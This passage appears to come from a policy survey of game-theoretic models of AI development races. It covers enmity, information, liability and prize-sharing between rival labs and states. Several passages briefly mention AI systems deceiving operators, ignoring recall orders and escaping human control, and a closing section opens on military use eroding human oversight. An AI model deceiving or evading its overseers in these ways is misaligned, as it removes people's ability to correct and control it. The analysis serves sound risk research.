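- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e, between 0 and 1, is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

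Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so μ measures how much skill counts compared with skipping precautions. At μ = 2, the best possible team leads the worst by two points, twice what the worst could gain by dropping all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then face the same problem, choose the same s and win with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the team gains εse/μ. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

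se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety (s = 1). The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A team with capability c beats all its rivals with probability (c/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Cutting its safety by ε lets it overtake rivals who are more capable by up to ε/(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. Setting the gain equal to the cost, as before, gives

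se(n − 1) = c(1 − s′), so s = c/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams gamble. Averaging the winner's risk over all possible draws gives a disaster probability of 1 − μn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If every team knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's capability advantage over the second team. To beat a leader with safety s, the second team must set its own safety below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore gains nothing by undercutting the leader if s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ exceeds e. When μ is at least e, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ). When μ is smaller, the last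 term drops out.

Take two teams with maximal enmity and μ = 2. Without information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1 and the probability of disaster is 0. With private information, s = c/2. The better of two random draws between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the probability of disaster is 1/3. With public information, it is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12 = 5/12. The same formulas show what happens when one feature of the race changes:

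| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Third team added | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Enmity halved (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill counts half as much (μ = 1) | 50% | 67% | 67% |

### Why knowing more about a rival can raise the danger

In the two-team example, if the teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and each knows only its own, both think they are probably ahead. The winner chooses a safety level of 0.95, which leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster. If each team can see the other's capability, the leader knows that its rival is only 0.1 behind and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. Public information can also make a race safer. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, the chance of disaster is 40 percent when they are private but zero when they are public,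 because the weaker team can see that it has no hope of winning. On average, public information increases the risk in this example, but it reduces the risk when enmity (e) and μ are both low. At e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, it lowers the probability of disaster from 78 to 67 percent.

The result depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this rule in a model of two states developing a dangerous military technology. They add a parameter for decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. When luck plays a large part, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, and public information is safer than private information. Public information becomes more dangerous only when the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, this change occurs at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of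 a tenth of a point gives about a 65 percent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose historical cases to illustrate their model, so the cases fit it but hardly test it. They argue that secrecy was dangerous during the missile gap because the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind. After Sputnik, by contrast, the Soviet lead in satellites was public and narrow, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme that had not been a priority. That shows greater speed, which does not necessarily mean less safety. South Africa's secret nuclear weapons programme did not set off a race.

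*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would have to defend against it. A competitor may infer from the warning that the laboratory has pulled ahead, and speed up, even though the warning also shows that haste is dangerous. Laboratories with valuable leads therefore withhold warnings more often. Paying them to report can produce more warnings, but can also make each warning more likely to prompt rivals to speed up. If a laboratory's only reward for warning others is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings reduce the overall risk. Ding also cites OpenAI's account of starting work on a famous mathematical problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

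Seeing what a rival is doing is different from seeing how capable it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can react to what another does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither will develop the technology beyond a certain level, because each knows that if it stops, the other will too. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until a disaster happens. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release. Military programmes can hide capabilities for longer than companies with products to sell.

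There is a little evidence on how people behave when they can see a rival's moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning. The results did not support either of the two preregistered hypotheses. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses of 338 players, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. The effect of falling behind, named in the paper's title, was weaker and reached statistical significance in only one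 of the two fullest analyses. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment leaves out the danger to everyone else that worries the modellers.

### Enmity, skill and numbers in a military race

Military races differ from commercial ones most clearly in enmity, meaning how bad each side thinks it would be for its rival to win. Few executives would think a competitor's success as bad as a catastrophe, but a government might think so of an enemy that gained a decisive strategic advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute enmity to hostility between the rivals and the amount of power the technology would shift. The United States would presumably have taken smaller risks if its rival in building the atomic bomb had been Britain. Even bitter enemies are unlikely to sacrifice much safety to build a new fighter jet first, because finishing second would do them little harm.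 A race between the United States and China for superintelligence would combine hostility with very high stakes.

The value of μ is high when chips, engineers and electricity decide the outcome and skipping tests saves little time. America's large lead in computing power suggests a high μ, but the gap of only a few months between the best American and Chinese models suggests a lower one, since a long round of testing could use up the whole lead. Governments have little control over μ, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward technical approaches in which risk-taking gains little.

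The number of teams, n, depends on who decides how much testing is enough. As long as companies decide, the teams are the handful of companies at the frontier, most of them American. If the US government merged the American companies into one national project, n would fall, but e, the enmity between teams, might rise because government officials would then be judging the rival.

### Gan's model of three companies

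Unlike the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows the race over calendar time. The race begins when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when an AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three laboratories puts 5 percent of its computing power into safety research and decides how to divide the rest between making models more capable and serving customers.

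Keeping a powerful model in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both risks. A year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise be. Laboratories that go slowly therefore know more when they reach each dangerous level, although they also spend longer there.

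| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the single research share that would maximise the laboratories' joint profits, taking account of the risk that a catastrophe wipes them out. The race leads to a different result for two reasons. First, finishing earlier makes a laboratory more likely to gain commercial leadership. Second, a catastrophe would destroy the value of all three laboratories, but each counts only its own loss.

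A month saved is worth 2.75 percent to a laboratory, 0.25 percent because profits arrive sooner and 2.5 percent because its odds of winning the prize improve. Since the laboratory counts only a third of the losses, it accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by three times as much, about 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough, because somebody wins the prize however fast the laboratories go.

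If the prize is removed first, the threshold falls to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 points and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. If the laboratories must first count all the losses from their own research, the threshold falls to 2.75 points and the chance of catastrophe to 33 percent. Removing the prize after that closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The share of the gap attributed to the contest depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. Gan averages the shares from the two orders to get 65 percent, but that is a convention and does not measure how much of the danger the contest causes.

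Requiring more safety work reduces risk less when laboratories can respond by doing more capability research. In this example, if every laboratory has to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the racing risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the laboratories raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which leaves speed to each company, would not slow the race. However, the racing companies in the example use all their computing power for safety and capability research, leaving none to serve customers for more than a year. They can do this only because they are assumed to ignore current revenue. Real companies would probably offset less of the extra safety work.

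One company's restraint also achieves fairly little. If one of the three slows to the pace set by the common rule, the other two cut their capability research only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent.

Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results are not evidence that the danger is that high. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into capability research, and set the importance of the prize to produce that choice. With a starting risk of 25 percent, the common rule gives 3.8 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44 percent. The method fails at the median risks of 5 to 10 percent found in surveys of AI researchers, because below about 11.8 percent no value of the prize makes laboratories choose the assumed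 racing speed. The more robust finding is that competitors go faster than they would jointly choose, which holds in every case that Gan reports.

### More competitors

Adding competitors usually makes these races more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing laboratories, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Each new laboratory is one more rival that the others can take the prize from by moving faster, and one more whose losses they ignore. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, however, more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to come first in a larger field.

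*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among competing firms. In the model, dividing the pool among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a firm that stays out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rivals, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

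Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. If this carries over to states, then in a race between two countries, export controls that denied chips to the weaker country would slow it down, but might also leave it with less to spend on safety. Controls that kept a third or fourth country out of the race altogether would look better.

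### From companies to governments

The laboratories Gan describes count only their own commercial losses. A government answers for its population, so it has more reason to fear a catastrophe, but its security is also at stake in the competition. No authority can impose a common rule on two rival governments the way a government can on the companies within its borders.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries, replaces the commercial prize with strategic control. For illustration, Gan assumes that full control is worth four times as much to a country as everything else it would keep by surviving, and says that no evidence guides this choice. The trailing country starts six months behind, and 81 percent of its early progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Because there is less to copy as the gap closes, it needs 12 months to catch a leader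 that stops. On these assumptions, a leader has time for more precautions than a six-month lead suggests.

If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent. This reduction depends on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger everywhere, for example by a defensive intervention. If each country's programme instead remains dangerous until that country finishes, the chance is 79 percent even if both pause for two years.

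Domestic safety rules can also backfire when a foreign rival keeps racing. Gan finds that a monthly ceiling on risk lowers the chance that the leader causes a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one. The ceiling slows the leader mostly in the late stage of the race, when the follower can catch up using systems that are very capable but less carefully developed. The result depends on when the delay comes, so domestic rules need not always backfire.

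Emery-Xu and colleagues add two features that make races between states more dangerous. In the basic models only the winner can cause the disaster, but in a real AI race both sides would run powerful systems. When the loser's safety matters too, each side benefits less from its own care, so both take less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do. A democracy then lowers its safety standards when it faces an autocracy, because it expects the autocracy to take less care. Milder rivalry gives a better result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states deciding whether to deploy risky technology, because a moderately hostile laggard uses the technology only if it catches up with the leader.

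### Does safety cost speed?

All of these arguments assume that the safety tax is substantial, but it may be small for some safety work. By Gan's formula, a laboratory in an 18-month race would finish about 18 days later if it doubled its safety research by taking five percentage points of computing power from capability research. It would lose no time if it took that computing power from its customers instead. The tax is much larger when a laboratory stops training until it understands the results of a test, because it falls a day further behind with every day it waits.

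Safety work that makes AI systems easier to control may even help a competitor win, particularly in war. An army cannot rely on an agent that ignores a recall order, and commanders can use systems they trust for more tasks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar argument about business in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. As the work of AI agents becomes cheap and plentiful, they expect the advantage to pass to firms that can reliably steer the agents and certify what they produce.

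Armstrong and colleagues' model can accommodate this reply. Suppose that safety effort recovers a fraction v of the performance it sacrifices, so that the score is c − (1 − v)s. Dividing every score by 1 − v leaves the ranking unchanged and turns the game into the original one, with μ/(1 − v) in place of μ. If v is one half, μ doubles. For two bitter rivals who start at μ = 1 and know only their own capabilities, this reduces the probability of disaster from 67 to 33 percent. The probability falls to zero only if safety effort recovers all the performance it sacrifices.

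The size of v depends on the kind of safety. A military buyer will pay for a drone that returns when recalled, because failures show up in testing. It has less reason to pay for research into whether a model would deceive its operators in a situation that has never arisen, since the answer won't improve results in the next exercise. Catalini and colleagues see the same weakness in markets. They argue that when a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, it becomes rational for each firm to deploy unverified agents, and hidden risks build up. Loss of control is more likely to come from failures that are hard to detect than from weapons that plainly disobey, so military self-interest addresses only part of the problem.

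### How much the winner takes

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first team to finish takes everything, whereas Gan assumes that a laboratory finishing a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. The outcome is very sensitive to this assumption. If a head start matters half as much, the racing risk falls from 75 to 49 percent, and if it matters twice as much, the risk rises to 81 percent.

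For states, the assumption means believing that winning the race would bring a decisive strategic advantage, which is most plausible if AI soon speeds up its own development. But racers act on what they believe about the prize, right or wrong, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can itself raise the risk.

### Whether safety effort works

The safety case against racing depends on extra time for research making AI safer. If safety research taught nothing, going slowly would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, so racing laboratories would not slow down and the common rule would not require them to. Armstrong and colleagues assume that enough safety effort removes the danger completely, a convenient simplification that has not been shown to hold for frontier AI. Gan puts a number on the effect of safety research, but derives it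 from another judgement by the AI Futures Project, that strict safety requirements would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent.

More productive safety research would reduce the danger, but competitors would offset some of the benefit by racing faster. If research becomes 25 percent more productive, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent at the original racing speed, but ends up at 66 percent once the laboratories speed up in response. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that faster progress in safety favours restraint, but that mutual racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as firms can develop AI.

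Gan also leaves out any danger after the race ends, assuming that an AI that surpasses human scientists and is still under control could help align its successors. If it could not help, a slow and careful race would only postpone much of the risk, and rivals would have to keep up their safety effort for as long as they kept building stronger systems.

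## Whether a danger shared by all sides restrains them

Competition gives rivals a reason to hurry, but a catastrophe that would strike all of them gives them a reason to stop. The common argument for restraint makes these claims:

- Losing control of advanced AI would ruin every side, including the one that built it.
- States want to survive more than they want anything else.
- Governments can come to understand how large the danger is.

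If all this is true, states should hold back once the danger is large enough and they know it. The usual precedent is the Cold War, when each superpower refrained from attacking the other because it expected to be destroyed in return.

But restraint protects a state only if its rival also holds back. If the rival deploys a dangerous AI anyway, the cautious state faces the same catastrophe and has also given up its chance of winning.

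### The cancellation argument

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, turns this problem into a formal result. Two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The AI works as intended with probability π, in which case it is worth V, and the follower gets a share S of that. If the AI fails, each state loses D. The leader also pays a development cost I. On average, the two states get:

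Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state faces the same expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows. The loss therefore cancels when the state compares the two, and leading is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). Since D does not appear in that expression, a worse catastrophe does not delay deployment.

Deployment is worthwhile in its own right only if the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). This threshold does rise with D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens with the size of the catastrophe. A state in that range expects deploying to leave it worse off, but deploys anyway because it expects to be even worse off if its rival goes first.

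### A two-state example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that deployment has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the prize is worth 10, the follower gets none of it, and development costs nothing. If both states deploy at once, each has an even chance of leading.

| What the two states do | Payoff to a state | If D = 25 | If D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It deploys and its rival waits | 8 − 0.2D | 3 | −12 |
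| It waits and its rival deploys | −0.2D | −5 | −20 |
| Both deploy | 4 − 0.2D | −1 | −16 |

If the rival deploys, deploying is better than waiting by 4, whatever the value of D. This is Tan's cancellation.

At D = 25, deploying is also better if the rival waits, because 3 is more than 0. Each state therefore deploys regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

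At D = 100, a state whose rival waits does better by waiting too, because deploying alone would leave it 12 worse off. Mutual waiting is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual deployment. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt, in which both sides prefer to cooperate but neither wants to do so alone.

The switch comes at D = 40, where a state that deploys alone gains nothing. Below D = 20 there is no dilemma, because the states gain more on average if both deploy than if both wait.

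### Where the models disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, finds that cooperation can be stable. In its model, it is certain that one of two countries will develop AGI, and each chooses between a steady pace and an accelerated one. The first to succeed receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c. A country that keeps a steady pace while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first.

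Accelerating alone is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is less, a steady pace on both sides is an equilibrium. For example, with A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.2, the threshold is c = 3.

The shared cost, c, cancels in this model too. If a country's rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does, so it accelerates as well, however large c is. Tan therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues on the mathematics but disagrees about what a state should expect of its rival. Tan replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, whereas once a race is under way the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

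In the two-state example, the suicide region begins at D = 40, the same point at which mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium. Both papers describe the same situation, but Tan considers only a state that expects its rival to deploy. Tan's analysis shows why a race is hard to leave once everyone expects it to continue, but it does not show that states would start one or that they could not stop if their expectations changed.

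Tan's contrast with nuclear weapons has the same limitation. Tan argues that deterrence worked in the Cold War because a state that waited survived. But this assumes that the alternative to a nuclear first strike is peace, while the alternative to deploying AGI is a rival deploying it. A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, assigns illustrative payoffs to a nuclear standoff in which each side can weaken the other's retaliation by striking first. A state gets 0 if nobody strikes, −2 if it strikes first and suffers retaliation, −4 if both strike, and −5 if it waits and is hit. This is also a trust dilemma. A state that was sure of being attacked would do better to strike (−4 rather than −5), so nuclear peace also depended on what each state expected the other to do.

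Tan points out that the United States and China sped up their AI programmes in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. That fits the cancellation argument, but governments that thought the danger was small would have done the same. There is also little evidence so far that either government is racing to superintelligence, so it is doubtful that a rival's deployment should be treated as the default.

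### How much trust is enough

In a trust dilemma, a state has to judge how likely its rival is to wait. In the example, waiting is the better choice if that probability is above 20/(D − 20). This threshold is 50 percent at D = 60, 25 percent at D = 100, and 5 percent at D = 420. A greater danger therefore lets a state restrain itself with less assurance that its rival will do the same, though it does not guarantee restraint.

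Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make this point in general terms and use it to argue that cooperation on superintelligence is achievable. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which requires a jump in capability too fast for anyone else to match. They argue that this same assumption makes the race extremely dangerous. Such a jump would leave very little time to develop methods of control, and a system that could defeat every army would be deadly to its own makers if they lost control of it. Rivals who saw the jump coming might attack first. Even if all went well, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

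They do not conclude that a state concerned with its own survival will always hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, they will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. But even leaders who reject Compton's view would hold back if they thought the chance of China building a superintelligence was below 10 percent.

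The forum post adds that fear of losing cannot turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct in the example, because a state can lose to its rival only if the rival deploys, so the switch between the two games stays at D = 40 however bad losing is. But fear of losing does raise how much trust is required. At D = 100, the required likelihood that the rival will wait rises from 25 percent to 40 percent if a state loses 10 when its rival succeeds, and to 79 percent if domination by the rival is as bad as the catastrophe itself. Bitter enemies could still have an equilibrium in which both wait, but small doubts would upset it.

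### The self-interest case for a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that a state may have reason to pause even if its rival does not. In its model, each state either races, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its AI as safe as possible. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and its AI is then safe. If the two states are evenly matched, one state's pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 percent even though the other is racing, so the shared loss no longer cancels out completely when a state compares racing with pausing.

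The outcome depends on C, the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence as a multiple of the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little uncertainty about what it takes to win, the formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| From 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
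| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the boundaries fall to 0.8 and 5.9. An unequal race is harder to stop, because a state that is well behind may see its rival's pause as its only chance to overtake.

The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on surveys in which researchers gave very different answers. At 5 percent, the boundaries would be 2.9 and 5.2, so it would take a worse catastrophe to make a mutual pause possible. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states have the same estimate of the danger and that each chooses only once. Their result shows that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but whether it is in the interest of the United States or China today depends on values of C that nobody has measured.

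### Whether the first deployment settles everything

The cancellation argument depends on the race having one winner. Tan assumes that once the leader has deployed, the follower can neither make matters worse nor recover. This would be roughly true if the first working AI dominated every rival, but the leader's advantage may be smaller or shorter-lived. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from superintelligence, and other writers who think espionage would soon erase any lead.

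If both states ended up running dangerous systems, each would add to the risk. In the example, two independent 20 percent risks combine to 36 percent (1 − 0.8²). A state that deploys after its rival gains an expected prize of 3.2 but adds 0.16D to its expected loss, so it does better to stay out if D is above 20. If D is above 40, it does better to wait whatever its rival does, and fear alone restrains both sides. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, by contrast, dangerous systems on both sides made the race riskier, because both states were going to build and chose only how carefully to do it.

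A less decisive prize therefore encourages restraint, because coming second would be less harmful and a second dangerous system would really add to the risk. It also weakens one part of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman show that a race for total military dominance would defeat its own purpose, but governments may race for smaller gains, such as better cyber weapons or a larger market share. Such a race could still lead to a loss of control, and its participants would see less reason to fear it.

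### Different beliefs about the danger

With a prize of 10 and a loss of 100, a state has reason not to deploy alone only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above 10/(10 + 100), or about 9 percent. Suppose one government's estimate is 20 percent and the other's is 5 percent. For the less worried government, the expected value of deploying alone is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so it will deploy whatever its rival does. If the more worried government knows this, it has no reason to wait. The race will therefore start if one government is complacent, or if the other wrongly believes that it is.

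Governments are unlikely to agree on the danger when specialists do not. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event of the safety organisation FAR.AI. The group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to let AI systems design their successors. Its suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants had been imagining fundamentally different outcomes.

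Rendall and colleagues expect that, without direct evidence, policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would reduce their urge to race for it as well as their fear of it. The most dangerous case is a government that thinks superintelligence is worth racing for but doesn't believe in the risk of losing control.

States may also disagree about whose AI is safer. If a state's own AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the state believes its rival's has a 30 percent chance, then at D = 100 being first is worth 18 more than being second, instead of the 8 it would be worth if the state thought the risks were equal. Tan calls the extra 10 the "saviour premium". The premium grows with D, so if a state is sure its rival will deploy, it hurries more the worse it thinks a catastrophe would be. Both states can believe their own AI is safer, though at least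 one of them must be wrong.

People also may not respond to danger as these models assume. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the loss was private, so it could not cancel out. Two players who always chose the safe move could expect 59 points each, while two who always chose the unsafe move could expect 27 each when the maximum risk was 60 percent and 7 when it was 90 percent. Yet the higher risk did not make participants more careful. They were individuals playing for small stakes, not governments with advisers, but the result is a reason not to assume that greater danger automatically brings more caution.

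### One decision or many

Tan's game ends when someone deploys, and Roussel and colleagues also let each state decide only once. In practice, developers build a series of models, each more capable than the last. A government can slow down, watch what its rival does and speed up again.

Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in their model of two firms that can change speed at any time, which they think might also apply to the United States and China. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms race. In a middle range they may race or pace themselves, and at high risk only pacing is an equilibrium. The firm in front then stops at some point until safety research or its rival catches up. Greater danger restrains the firms in this model because a pause by the leader reduces the risk at once. The model is less useful for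 the present question because it assumes that the firms' choices don't affect the progress of safety research.

In the repeated version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Suppose that a country would gain 1, after subtracting the shared cost, by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, a steady pace is stable as long as it earns 0.11 more per round than accelerating would before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 1 more. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND paper (Root, 2026), finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

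If AI began to improve itself very quickly, however, many small steps could become something close to a single irreversible decision. Tan's model would then describe the last stage of a race better than the years before it. States that wanted to use those earlier years would have to build trust before doing so felt urgent.

### Warning disasters

Tan doubts that a limited AI disaster, an equivalent of Chernobyl, would frighten governments into cooperating, as some people expect. Tan's examples include an AI that cuts off power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid, and a trading program that sets off a financial crash. Such an event might convince states that the shared danger, D, is larger than they had thought, but since D cancels out of their calculations, they would carry on racing. Those who trusted their own AI more than their rival's would speed up. Tan allows one exception,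 a disaster severe enough to make governments change the rewards of the race.

This prediction holds for a state that is certain its rival will deploy. For other states, a larger D can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, as it does in the example when D rises from 25 to 100. A disaster would also change beliefs about how likely a catastrophe is, and that probability does not cancel out. At D = 25, raising the probability from 20 to 30 percent lowers the payoff of deploying alone from 3 to −0.5, which makes mutual waiting an equilibrium. In Tan's own formula, the prize needed to justify leading rises when the AI is less likely to work.

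The harm from a limited disaster is also not fully shared, because most of it falls on one country. Abraham and colleagues note that small accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls development and reduces the advantage of moving first. But a backlash in only one country might encourage its rival to continue.

Warnings have so far produced institutions and statements, but no agreed limit between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues cite three developments as evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously: the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results, and the network of national AI safety institutes that followed. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. After the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026, the heads of several leading American companies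 supported slower development, but the White House accord of September let each company set its own pace. None of these events was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, so the claim that a larger disaster would change nothing is still untested.

### Liability and prize-sharing between states

Tan proposes changing the rewards directly through a liability scheme. A developer would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost would not cancel out as a shared loss does. Tan calculates that the penalty should be 2D, the combined loss of both states, but acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin.

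That figure may be larger than necessary. Tan's formula applies the penalty only if the AI fails, but under the proposal the developer would lose its deposit for any uncertified deployment. If the loss is certain, the deposit has to match only the advantage of leading, not the damage from a catastrophe, so in the two-state example a deposit of 8 would be enough even at D = 100.

A government can collect such a deposit from companies, but the United States and China have no authority above them to demand the money, certify the AI or keep the deposit. Sanctions could partly replace the deposit, but a state that expected to dominate the world would expect to escape them. Liability between states would therefore work best when the prize is modest and the possible accidents are limited, which is also when restraint is least urgent.

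The other remedy is to share the prize. If leader and follower each got half, neither would gain by being first. The follower's share has to be about 48 percent, by Tan's formula, to bring deployment into line with the two states' joint interest when D is 100 and development costs 2. A smaller share would still help. In the example without development costs, promising the follower a quarter of the prize halves the trust required at D = 100, from 25 to 12.5 percent.

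But the follower has to believe the promise, and the winner would have to keep it when nobody could force it to. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the rewards when survival is at stake. It would be more credible to share in advance, for instance by giving both countries access to the same medical and industrial uses of AI as they appear. Military dominance is harder to divide. A government that fears subjugation will still worry that its rival could disarm it, even if it receives a share of the profits.

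## How military use can weaken human control over AI

Armed forces have to decide how much work to hand over to the AI models they already have, and those decisions could weaken human control even if no government races to superintelligence. Machines may propose actions faster than people can review them. Staff may come to approve recommendations they cannot check. Models may gain access to weapons, networks and secrets. Armed forces may also hide failures from outsiders who could learn from them.

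The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, a rule that a person must approve an action before a machine carries it out. But the person may give that approval without enough time or information to judge the action.

### Speed

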